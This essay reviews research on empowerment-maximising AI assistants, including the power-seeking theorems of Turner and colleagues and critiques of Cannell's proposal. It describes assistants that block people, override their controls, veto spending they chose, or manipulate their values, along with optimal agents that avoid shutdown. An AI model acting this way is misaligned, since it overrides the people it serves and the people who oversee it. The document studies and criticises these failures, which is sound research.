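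In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, a program trained to imitate human players took the person's place. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored about 91 with the new method, 69 with a random assistant, 39 with an assistant that tried to infer the person's reward, and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. Scores were low in a ring-shaped kitchen, where the team scored 8.4 with the new method and about 6 with each of the others.

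Myers and colleagues also found that an assistant choosing whatever looked most empowering at each step did far worse than one that planned ahead with a discount factor of 0.9.

### How the horizon changes what an assistant does

An assistant of this kind has two horizons. One is how far ahead the measure counts options, and the other is how much weight the assistant gives to its future scores. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, varied the two separately. A *leader* had already learned to fetch an apple on a small grid. The assistant did not know this goal, and its reward was either the number of states the leader could reach within *n* steps or the entropy of the leader's future position. They tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. On this grid, 12 steps was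 as good as an unlimited horizon.

In the first scenario, a door separated the leader from the apple and stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. With longer horizons and the higher discount factor, the assistant stood on the switch and the leader got through. With a short horizon and the lower discount factor, the assistant did nothing useful.

In the second scenario, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor and the door was always open, so the leader needed no help. With the higher discount factor, the assistant kept out of the way when the horizon was long, but when the horizon was short it stood at the entrance to the corridor and blocked the leader.

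This happens because someone in a narrow corridor can only go forwards or back. A one-step measure gives the corridor a low score, so an assistant that gives weight to future scores will try to keep the leader out. Over 12 steps, the leader has time to go in and come out, so being in the corridor barely lowers the score, while blocking it would put several squares out of reach. Giving future scores more weight without lengthening the measure's horizon can therefore make the assistant more obstructive. The household robot might similarly keep the resident out of a narrow hallway that leads to the front door.

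A longer horizon does not help every estimator. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested Du and colleagues' method on the same grids at every horizon from 1 to 12. The assistant opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear at horizons of 1 and 2, so it did both only at a horizon of 2. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's estimate includes some of the assistant's own options.

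A long horizon was impractical in larger environments, so Franzmeyer and colleagues used the entropy of the leader's next action to estimate the leader's choice. In a foraging game, the leader could collect an apple only if the assistant stood on another side of it at the same moment. An assistant trained to increase the leader's one-step choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward.

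In a game of tag, three pursuers chased a leader while three assistants, invisible to the other players, tried to protect it. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the assistants were absent or acted at random. The assistants also did better than a team that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute this to more frequent feedback. A shared reward gave the assistants little feedback until a pursuer caught the leader, whereas the options open to the leader changed at every step.

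A one-step measure worked in these games because the leader's immediate freedom happened to correlate with success. A leader that is about to be caught has only one good way to run, so its next action is predictable. But a leader with no hope of escape might be indifferent between all its actions, which would give it the highest possible score. The researchers also calculated the score directly from the leader's policy, which gave the assistants an advantage that a household robot would lack.

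### The empowerment of language models

Estimating options is harder with language models because the same state can be described in many ways. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" mean the same thing, but a method that counts distinct observations treats them as two outcomes. Song and colleagues therefore convert each text into a list of numbers that depends mainly on its meaning, then apply the contrastive method of Myers and colleagues. They wanted to measure how capable a model is without writing a test for every goal, and did not train any model to increase its own or anyone else's empowerment.

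The first tests of the estimates used a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where effective empowerment can be calculated directly. With randomly reworded descriptions, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits on the grid, compared with 0.05 bits for the new method.

They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites. They compared empowerment with success using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put things in the same order and 0 when there is no relation. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four sites, with no clear relation on the shopping site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, it was only 0.39. Simple measures of the variety in a model's behaviour had even lower correlations with success, from −0.04 to 0.16.

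Some of the failures resemble the recorder that gave a resident a perfect score for typing. The model's actions affected what came next, but the effects were worthless. Qwen2.5-32B often left the copy of Reddit for the real site, which gave it many new pages to visit but did not help with its task. In a customer-service test, small models scored higher than the larger model because they invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages in return.

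The estimates were more useful for spotting when a model gained access to something. In a version of the shopping administration site where GPT-4o had to find a hidden username and password, it logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average score of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. A monitor might use jumps like this to notice that an AI had gained new powers, without needing a list of every power to watch for. However, an action's true score can't be negative, so the estimates have errors of at least 0.09 bits.

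### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to empower people. Their assistant suggests the next piece of a program, which the programmer can accept or reject. Such assistants often write too much and make decisions that the programmer would have made differently. Ellis and colleagues wanted theirs to write the obvious part and then stop.

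Their method, called Empower, starts with programs that somebody has already written. It picks a random point in a program and asks a language model how likely the text that follows is. It then trains the assistant to suggest the longest continuation of *i* tokens (words or parts of words) for which

−log₂ π(next *i* tokens | program so far) < η

where π is the language model's probability and η is a threshold. When η is 0.32, the continuation as a whole must have a probability above 80 per cent. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5. The first three together have a probability of 0.91, but all four have only 0.46, so the assistant learns to stop after the third and leave the fourth to the programmer.

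Ellis and colleagues tested this on 554 competitive programming problems, with a larger language model in the role of the programmer. They compared it with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to suggest a fixed or random number of tokens. The table shows the share of problems solved:

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
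| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every row, although its lead in the fifth is about the size of the statistical error. The acceptance rate was a poor guide to the value of suggestions. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the programmer accepted 54 per cent of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and 32 per cent from Empower, but solved far more problems with Empower.

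In a double-blind study, 18 people each worked on a problem with Empower and with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens. They preferred Empower 78 per cent of the time. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained model's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower. There was no significant difference in how relevant they found the two assistants' suggestions.

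The study is decent evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less, but weaker evidence that empowerment is the reason. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. A model trained to make fewer and shorter suggestions might have done as well. The simulated tests are more informative because they included assistants trained on short continuations. The study also used a much looser threshold than those tests, η = 4, which allows any continuation with a probability above 1 in 16.

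The mathematical link to empowerment is quite weak. Ellis and colleagues show that the information which a programmer's next token carries about the future text cannot exceed the entropy of that token:

I(next token; future text | program so far) ≤ H(next token | program so far)

A predictable token has low entropy, so the programmer has little influence by typing it and might as well leave it to the assistant. Getting from this inequality to the method requires assuming that a language model's probabilities are close to the programmer's, that one observed token gives a good enough estimate of the entropy, and that the programmer would accept a suggestion identical to what they wrote. The result does not prove that accepting the suggestion increases the programmer's empowerment afterwards.

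An unpredictable token may also be unimportant. If the future text includes the token, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and an arbitrary variable name counts as much as an equally unpredictable choice of algorithm. Programmers may not mind naming their own variables, so this matters less for a coding assistant than it would for a powerful AI that searched for ways to raise the score.

The effective horizon is also only one action long, because Ellis and colleagues use Myers and colleagues' measure with a discount factor of 0. Their assistant learns to leave the next decision to the programmer, but nothing in its training reflects whether the code it suggests will be easy to change a month later.

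## Whether more options always serve the person who has them

Suppose an assistant could estimate the resident's options perfectly, and counted only options that a person could find and use. Increasing them might still be a poor way to help. Cannell's essay on empowerment argues that it would be close to the best way, and that a safe AI needs no detailed model of human values because "it simply needs to empower us". The argument has four premises:

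1. More options help with almost any goal.
2. As the discount factor approaches 1, the best plans for different goals converge on gaining options.
3. What matters most to people is in the long term, so their discount factors are high enough for this convergence to apply.
4. The person whose options the AI increases remains the same person.

If all four are true, an assistant never has to find out what the resident wants. It can gather knowledge, wealth, health and influence for the resident, as a patient, selfish AI would for itself.

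Cannell supports the third premise partly with an argument from evolution. People reproduce roughly 30 years after birth, or about a hundred billion cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms. No brain can plan that far ahead, so evolution gave us drives that help with nearly any goal, such as curiosity and the desire for social status. On this view, much of the apparent complexity of human values comes from a set of shortcuts to having more options.

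### What the theorems on power-seeking prove

The first two premises have some mathematical support from Turner and colleagues. A simple example shows how their theorems work. A resident of a flat stands between two doors. The left door leads to a study and locks permanently behind them. The right door leads to a hall, where they can stay or go on to the kitchen, the bedroom or the garden, whose doors also lock permanently behind them. There are 120 ways to rank these five places. The study comes first in 24 of them, so a resident who cares only about where they end up should go right under the other 96.

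The proof does not require counting every ranking. Take any goal that makes the study the best place, and swap the values of the study and the kitchen. The hall side is now best. Every goal that favours the study has a partner like this, so the study can never have a majority. Turner and colleagues use this idea to prove three main results:

- A state with more options has at least as much POWER (the average of the best reward an agent could get, over many goals) for most distributions over goals.
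- An action that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions.
- When the discount factor is 1, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger of two sets of final situations. Shutdown is a single final situation, so they tend to avoid it.

"Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour the larger side as favour the smaller one.

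The first two results hold for every discount factor but require a strict symmetry: after some pairs of states are swapped, the futures on the smaller side must exactly match some of those on the larger side. The second result also requires that the agent cannot reach either side by any other action. The third result compares only long-run behaviour, so it applies to many more environments. All three assume a finite number of states and an agent that follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues also note that seeking POWER can be a detour for most goals. Because POWER is an average, a route that is much better for a few goals can have higher POWER than one that is slightly better for the majority.

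These theorems support Cannell's first premise better than his second. With independent values between 0 and 1, the hall has a POWER of 0.80, like room A, and the locked kitchen has 0.50. An assistant that maximised the resident's POWER would therefore try to keep them in the hall, although staying there is best under only 24 of the 120 rankings. As the discount factor approaches 1, the plans for different goals increasingly share a first step but still differ in their last step, and nearly all the reward comes after that last step.

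### From the theorems to real agents

Philosophers have recently examined how far these results apply to real agents. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the assumption of rewards at every step and considers any agent that maximises expected utility over final outcomes. He asks what such an agent would probably choose if we knew only that it had goals, not what they were. The agent is more likely than not to choose one situation over another if it offers everything the other does and something more. If it also widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, as more money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

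But real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what an agent with unknown goals would probably do. His proof compares a power to veto with a power to promote. Suppose a lottery will pick one of four outings for the resident. With a veto, they can remove one outing, which leaves the other three equally likely. With a boost, they can raise one outing's chance to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. Which power is better depends on the resident:

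| Resident | Expected value with the veto | Expected value with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Hates one outing (0), happy with the rest (1) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Loves one outing (1), bored by the rest (0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An assistant that has to choose between the two powers needs some information about the resident's values, though much less than a full account of them. It needs information about whether the resident is easy or hard to please.

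Tarsney thinks the results are more informative about agents that could get near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. This helps Cannell's argument, which concerns an AI far more capable than people. But Tarsney adds that pursuing power in a world like ours usually carries great risks and rules out some desirable options, such as a quiet, private life.

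Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that the literature tends to treat as one: that power would help agents with many different goals, and that such agents would pursue it. For example, he says money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

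He also argues that the counting in the theorems can easily be made to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. We could then keep AI systems harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much the same, we give up the counting method that made shutdown look unattractive.

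Thorstad argues against the fear that AI systems will take power from people, and Cannell's argument can withstand some of his objections. To justify increasing the resident's options, Cannell needs to claim only that power is useful, not that anyone will pursue it. Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. This objection is weaker here because an assistant that knows nothing about the resident's goals has a fair reason to average over many possible goals. It loses that reason once the resident says they want to go to the study.

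The bank robbery is still an objection to Cannell. The money would increase the resident's options, but the resident would not want an assistant to steal it for them. Dreamland is also a problem, since an assistant could build a Dreamland for the resident as easily as it could attach a keystroke recorder.

### Giving up options on purpose

People sometimes want fewer options. Zhao, commenting on Cannell's essay, gives the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who let others tie them to a tree. Zhao argues more generally that we want to be able to commit to a decision and live with its consequences.

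Cannell replies that most such cases trade one kind of power for another. The tourist spends money and comes back with knowledge and a good story, which has some social value. This is often true, but it cannot explain every case. A tourist who planned never to mention the trip might still want to go, and an assistant that maximised options would approve only if the story was worth more than the fare. Cannell accepts that some choices trade options for enjoyment, and gives the example of an expensive meal eaten at home alone.

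The protester tied in front of a bulldozer is a harder case, because the protest depends on their being unable to leave. The driver has to stop if they know the protester is stuck, but may start the bulldozer to make the protester move if they know the protester can walk away. An assistant that quietly loosened the knots would add an option, but could ruin the protest if the driver found out. Kreps's formula for valuing menus misses this too, because it leaves out how other people react to what is on the menu.

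The principle can allow the protest if the assistant measures the protester's options only at the moment they decide, because tying oneself to a tree is also an option to protect. But most proposals add up options over time. Over the whole day, the protester's score would be high in the morning and then near zero for hours, which would give the assistant a reason to prevent the protest.

Another commenter, JenniferRM, describes the most extreme case, in which she lives for 500 years, climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then decides that she has had enough and wants to die. Cannell agrees that an AI that optimised only for her empowerment would never want her to give up, but suggests that by then she might be powerful enough for its wishes not to matter. She answers that if she has to overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something she may validly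 want, the proposal has failed. The same objection would apply if she wanted a smaller reduction in her power, because the AI would prefer her to keep the maximum.

Cannell also argues that preventing suicide is the right result. His example is Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray causes a benign tumour in his brain. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. Cannell says most people who want to die want their suffering to end, and would choose to live without it if they could.

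This argument is persuasive about Bob, and about many real people in a crisis that could pass. It doesn't cover JenniferRM's case, where nothing has gone wrong with the person's brain, or a dying patient whose pain nobody can relieve. Another commenter notes that several countries allow euthanasia. Cannell would have to assume that a wish to die is always a malfunction to extend the argument to everyone. He concedes elsewhere in the discussion that the convergence clearly fails for people who want to die, which makes them an exception to the first premise.

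### Money that nobody spends

Charlie Steiner, also commenting on the essay, raises an objection that applies to everyone. He argues that an AI whose only goal is for him to be powerful would oppose his using that power, because doing so might exhaust it.

Suppose the resident has £10,000 in a savings account, earning 5 per cent a year, and wants to spend £1,000 of it on a trip. Assume that the number of things they can afford is proportional to their balance, so doubling the balance adds one bit.

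| Years from now | Balance without the trip | Balance with the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10,000 | £9,000 |
| 10 | £16,289 | £14,660 |
| 30 | £43,219 | £38,897 |

The trip reduces the resident's options by log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits. Both balances grow at the same rate, so the loss is 0.15 bits in every later year as well. Without discounting, the total loss is 4.6 bits after 30 years and 15 bits after 100. The trip adds no options to offset this loss, because a pleasant memory does not let the resident do anything new. The assistant therefore advises against it. If the resident asks again next year with £10,500, the comparison is the same, so an assistant that maximises options without discounting advises against the trip every year.

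Suppose the resident is very patient, will live for exactly 30 more years, cares only about the size of their one great trip, and has nobody to leave money to. Their best plan is to save for 29 years and then spend all £41,161 on the trip. The option-maximiser would support the saving but oppose the spending in the last year. Cannell's second premise therefore holds for the 29 years of saving but fails for the trip, which is the only part of the plan that benefits the resident.

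Cannell accepts that a long-term view favours saving over spending. He suggests giving the AI a discount factor that matches the person's own, so that it would give up some long-term options for short-term ones. This helps when the money buys options. Suppose that instead of a trip, the £1,000 buys a year's travel pass, which raises this year's score by 1 bit on balance but costs 0.15 bits in every later year. The pass is worth buying if

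0.152 × γ/(1 − γ) < 1

which is true when γ is below about 0.87. At γ = 0.8, the later losses come to 0.61 bits and the assistant approves. At γ = 0.9, they come to 1.37 bits and it refuses. The trip is different because it buys no options in any year. Its cost shrinks as γ falls, but there is never a gain to set against it, so no discount factor makes the assistant approve.

A cut-off date has its own problems. Zhao points out that a short one makes the AI short-sighted, while with a long one it never lets you spend your money. Also, if the assistant counts options only up to the end of 2040, it has no reason to avoid a plan that leaves the resident bankrupt on 1 January 2041.

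### The co-pilot that hovers

An experiment by Du and colleagues produced a small version of this problem. They gave an assistant the reward

R = R_original + c × (the person's estimated empowerment)

where R_original covers everything else the assistant should do, such as avoiding collisions, and the weight c sets how much the person's options matter.

They began with a simulated person on a grid who was trapped by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. When four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, the results over 100 trials were:

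| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, without the true one | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases the person's options | 100% | 4.80 |

When inference failed, the assistant had put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, and neither moved again. The assistant that increased options avoided this but was slower, so inference is the better method when the list of goals is short and correct.

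The main test used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A co-pilot could override the player's controls and earned a reward for landing between the flags. It could not see where the flags were, but it had a record of the player's last 20 actions. The empowerment bonus depended on how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten simulated random sequences of actions.

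Twenty people each played 50 rounds with a co-pilot trained with the bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without it, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the bonus co-pilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 out of 7, against 5.55). They rated their own control higher with the bonus too (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Participants commented that the co-pilot steadied the lander but left them with less control over the side thrusters.

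How much the bonus helped depended on the pilot's weakness. One simulated pilot took a wrong action 30 per cent of the time. It landed in 11.6 per cent of rounds when flying alone, 8.5 per cent with the ordinary co-pilot and 30.7 per cent with the bonus. Another tended to repeat its previous action, and the bonus made no real difference to it. It landed in 37.3 per cent of rounds with the bonus and 38.4 per cent without it.

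Landing more often does not necessarily mean having more control. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) reports that eight people playing the same game landed at the goal 14.0 per cent of the time alone and 68.2 per cent with a co-pilot, but that the co-pilot reduced the players' autonomy. The set-ups differ, so the 68.2 per cent is not directly comparable with the 33 per cent.

The best weight on the bonus for simulated pilots was 0.001. When Du and colleagues set it too high, the co-pilot tended to override the player and hover. A reviewer of their paper suggested this might happen because, as the lander gets closer to the goal, more of the simulated sequences end in the same place, which lowers the bonus. The reviewer also asked what a wheelchair with this bonus would do at a busy road. Using a pedestrian crossing almost always ends on the other side, whereas a dash through traffic can end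 in many ways, so a measure based on variety might favour the dash.

Cannell's first reply to the hovering is that the weight is only a setting, and the co-pilot works when the setting is right. But the researchers found the right setting by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 and checking how often simulated pilots landed, which they could do only because they knew the pilots wanted to land.

His other reply is that the game is too short. Hovering is best only when empowerment is measured over a short period. In a more realistic world, the lander would have limited fuel, running out would kill the crew, and a safe landing would lead to years of further activity. Landing would then be the best plan for empowerment.

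Suppose the crew have enough fuel to hover for ten minutes, the mission lasts 1,000 minutes, and leftover fuel is useless after landing. The crew have 4 bits of options in each minute of hovering and 3 bits in each minute on the ground.

- Landing at once scores 1,000 × 3 = 3,000.
- Hovering for nine minutes and then landing scores 9 × 4 + 991 × 3 = 3,009.

The longer game makes the co-pilot land, but only at the last safe moment, whatever the pilot wants. If the ground offers 5 bits instead of 3, landing at once scores 5,000 and waiting scores 4,991, so the co-pilot lands straight away. Cannell's reply is therefore correct for missions where landing adds more options than it removes. A longer horizon fixed the corridor experiment for a similar reason, since the leader could walk out of the corridor again. But a longer horizon doesn't help someone whose destination is a dead end, such as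 a person spending the last of their savings on one trip.

### Combining long-term options with short-term preferences

Cannell's considered proposal is more modest than his slogan, and the "almost" in his title reflects this. The AI would learn what people want in the short term and use empowerment for the rest. One way to write this is

V = Σ γᵗ û(*sₜ*) for the steps before *T*, plus *w* × (options at *T*)

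where û is the AI's estimate of how much the person values each state, *T* is where the short term ends, and *w* is the value of one bit of later options. Cannell thinks that the short-term part is much easier to learn than the long-term part, which is plausible. It is easier to find out whether the resident would enjoy a trip this summer than what they will care about in 40 years.

This mixed objective handles the savings account example. If the trip is worth 5 points to the resident and removes 0.15 bits of later options, the assistant approves it whenever *w*, the weight on later options, is below about 33 points per bit. The mixed objective also fits the Lunar Lander evidence better than pure empowerment does. As the reviewer pointed out, the successful co-pilot already used a mixture, because it earned a reward for landing and could guess the landing location from the player's actions.

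The difficulty is now choosing *w* and *T*. At 50 points per bit, the assistant forbids the trip, just as a heavy bonus made the co-pilot hover. The right *w* also changes over a lifetime, since a large balance is worth much less to someone with a year to live, unless they want to leave it to somebody. The assistant also still objects to commitments that last beyond *T*, such as the later decades of lifelong religious vows.

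Du and colleagues suggest a different combination, in which the assistant pursues the person's goal when it is clear and increases their options when it is not. In their grid experiment, switching to empowerment would have rescued the failed trials by moving the block off the goal. Zhao considers a version with a separate module that detects when someone intends to commit to something, but doubts that it would work. The module would have to distinguish a considered commitment from an impulse, which is a large part of understanding people's values.

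Byrnes disagrees with Cannell about more than the choice of *w*. Cannell holds that fun and curiosity exist because they lead to empowerment. Byrnes does not dispute this as an account of evolution, but it would not follow that people want fun only as a means to empowerment. Steiner compares the mistake to saying that an AI that looked for compressible patterns would write beautiful music. Music is compressible, but maximising compressibility would not produce it. Similarly, friendship is often empowering, but an AI that searched for the most empowering life might not choose one with friends.

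### Changing the person

The fourth premise was that the person stays the same. Steiner doubts this, comparing gradual changes in a person's values to water running downhill. Some streams end in a local pond, and others join rivers that run to the sea. The sea troubles him because people with many different values could end up there, having forgotten the values they started with. An AI that maximised Steiner's power might persuade or rewrite him into wanting power for its own sake, and it would do the same to a sadist or to someone who only wanted paper clips.

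Another objection in the discussion compares two plans. In the first, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to the person on Tuesday. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to want power more, so that they gather the resources themselves from Tuesday onwards. If both plans end with the same options, the formula gives them the same score.

Cannell gives three answers. First, an AI much more capable than people would find it easier to make money for the person than to turn them into someone who earns it. Second, the AI would have no reason to change the person's long-term goals, because empowerment is useful whatever those goals are. Third, the AI has to find a particular person in next year's world to work out their empowerment then, so the calculation requires that they still exist.

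The first answer accounts for what the resident earns but not what they spend. However rich the AI makes them, it can make them richer still by removing their wish to travel. The second answer is right about a single moment, when the resident's empowerment doesn't depend on what they want, as with the drugged resident in the armchair. Over several years, though, their wishes affect their spending, which affects their later options, so the AI has a reason to change those wishes. Cannell partly accepts this, since he says the AI might have an incentive to change a person's discount rate to match its own.

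The third answer depends on how the AI recognises people. Suppose it counts a future person as the resident if they share at least 90 per cent of the resident's present traits. A maximiser will then change the other 10 per cent, choosing the traits that reduce the resident's options most, such as generosity or a love of expensive food. Steiner makes this point when he says that identity would only be a constraint on the search. A stricter test would leave less room for this, but it would also forbid some ordinary changes that come with age.

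The mixed proposal does not solve this problem either, and could make it worse. It rewards the AI for satisfying the resident in the short term and preserving their options in the long term. The AI would score well on both if the resident came to enjoy sitting at home, which is free, more than anything else.

### Preserving agency directly

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* starts from the worry that AI systems will change what people want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue in it that aligning an AI with human intentions is not enough for safety, because the AI can change those intentions to make them easier to satisfy. They propose that an AI should evaluate people's long-term agency separately from everything else it optimises, with a penalty for reducing it. By agency they mean the capacity to act effectively, which requires being able to predict the effects of one's actions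 and to change the world.

They support this with simulations in which an AI recommends actions to a simulated person who learns from the results. The person's values changed drastically even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. A weak influence can matter if it always pushes the same way. For example, if each day's recommendations moved the resident's tastes 1 per cent of the remaining distance towards whatever suited the assistant, and nothing pushed back, only 5 per cent of the original difference would remain after 300 days. The paper suggests a hard limit on how much an AI may influence values. Such a limit would address Steiner's worry more directly than a test of identity does, because it restricts what the AI does to the person and not only how the person turns out.

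The paper also says that people's *feeling* of being in control is poor evidence that they are, so AI systems will increasingly have to judge people's agency for them. That is a reasonable response to manipulation, since a successfully manipulated person will report that all is well, but it gives the AI a lot of authority. The paper says that agency should not depend on what people intend, even in the long term, so an AI might resist the choice of the protester, or of a person who wants to die, to preserve agency that the person no longer wants.

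Preserving agency is a weaker demand than maximising options, which is an advantage because an assistant that only has to avoid reducing the resident's agency gains nothing by keeping them in the hall or making them love money. How it treats the protester depends on which losses count against it. If only the losses it causes count, it can leave the knots alone, because the protester asked for them. If every loss counts, it has the same reason to untie them as an assistant that maximises options.

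## Options shared among several people and AI systems

Most of the examples so far involve one person acting almost alone. But people share kitchens, roads and meeting rooms, so what each person can do depends on what the others are doing.

Suppose two flatmates, Ann and Ben, each have a switch, and the hall lamp lights only when the switches are in different positions. If Ben leaves his switch down, Ann decides whether the lamp is on, so she has 1 bit of empowerment over it. If Ben sets his switch by tossing a coin, the lamp is on half the time whatever Ann does, so she has 0 bits. If he leaves it down 90 per cent of the time, she has 0.53 bits, although her own switch works equally well in all three cases.

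Together, Ann and Ben have 1 bit of empowerment, because they can turn the lamp on or off. Their individual figures do not add up to this. If we calculate each person's empowerment with the other's switch held still, the total is 2 bits. If we instead assume that the other person sets their switch by tossing a coin, the total is 0, although Ann and Ben could agree to light the lamp.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* avoids the double counting by calculating all agents' empowerment together. Each agent's actions are a signal for that agent and noise for the others. The method adjusts each agent's mix of actions in turn until no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing only its own mix (a *Nash equilibrium*). In the lamp example, every such equilibrium leaves one flatmate with 0 bits and the other with at most 1.

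Who moves last also matters. If Ann can see Ben's switch before she sets hers, she always gets the lamp she wants, even if he sets his by tossing a coin, and Ben has no control. The usual calculation leaves this out because it fixes every action in advance. Salge and Polani give this as their reason for not attempting a true multi-agent version of empowerment.

Another approach treats the group as a single agent. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), by van der Heiden and colleagues, defines *joint empowerment* as the channel capacity from everyone's combined actions to the next state. This is never less than any one agent's empowerment, and it gives the correct 1 bit for the lamp. But if an electrician disconnected Ann's switch, joint empowerment would still be 1 bit, because Ben could still work the lamp. An assistant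 that maximised joint empowerment would therefore have no reason to reconnect Ann's switch.

### Combining the options of a person and a robot

Salge and Polani's stand-in for Asimov's laws uses three separate quantities:

- *Human empowerment* is the capacity from the person's actions to the person's own senses. It is meant to protect the person.
- *Robot empowerment* is the capacity from the robot's actions to the robot's sensors. It is meant to make the robot look after itself.
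- *Human-to-robot transfer empowerment* is the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. It is meant to keep the robot responsive.

Salge and Polani added transfer empowerment because a robot that cared only about its own empowerment and the person's might wander off. In their simulation with the safety shutdown, transfer empowerment was highest in a ring around the person, at the distance where the person could switch the robot off by stepping towards it or leave it on by stepping away. The robot's own empowerment began to fall in the same ring. They conclude that control over a shared variable is a limited resource, so an agent that controls it completely leaves the other with no control.

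A robot can also raise transfer empowerment by reacting reliably to what the person does. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them, so the person could steer it from a distance. However, any consistent reaction raises the measure, even one the person doesn't want, such as breaking a different plate for each word they say.

The robot then needs a way to trade off the three quantities. Asimov's laws have a strict order, but Salge and Polani point out that some action will nearly always improve human empowerment slightly, so a strict order would make the robot ignore the other two quantities. In their example, it would also let every robot on earth be destroyed to save one person from a scratch. A weighted sum avoids this, but they know of no obviously correct weights.

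They suggest that human empowerment over a long enough horizon might make the weights unnecessary, since a world without robots would leave people with fewer options later. They offer this only as a conjecture, and it would help only with the trade-off between a person and a robot. It would not settle whose options should count for more when there are two people.

### Companions and villains in games

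In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used a weighted sum to control a computer-run companion in a simple dungeon game. The companion chose the action that maximised

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment + 0.3 × companion's influence on the player

They call this *coupled empowerment maximisation*. They found the weights by experiment, and the same weights worked in all their scenarios. The influence term measures the machine's influence on the human, the reverse of Salge and Polani's. They included it to keep the companion close enough to help. Without it, the companion would not follow the player into a narrow corridor, where it would have less room to move.

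When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the player's empowerment was highest if the companion faced the enemy at close range and fired, or stepped into the line of fire. In a scene with two enemies, the companion first escaped its own death, then rescued the player, who had more health, and then defended itself. Nobody had explicitly programmed any of this behaviour. But in one case the companion kept out of the player's way because it treated all the player's possible actions, including shooting it, as equally likely. The researchers fixed this by having it assume that the player would not kill it.

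*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) then gave the player's empowerment a negative weight. The character pushed the player into lava and blocked every way back when the weights were 0.5 on its own empowerment, −0.5 on the player's and 0.1 on its influence. Both studies describe the characters' behaviour in small hand-made scenes, so they show the range of behaviour the formula can produce, but not how reliably it produces it.

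### What happens to bystanders

Most assistants will serve one person in a place that others use too. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. The assistant has no goal of hindering the rest of the team, but they find it harder and harder to meet.

They define *bystander disempowerment* by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random:

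D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

Here J is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over time, with later steps discounted. If the bystander would have a total of 20 bits with the random assistant but has 15 with the trained one, D is 5 and the trained assistant has disempowered them. A random assistant also gets in people's way, so a comparison with no assistant present could give a different answer.

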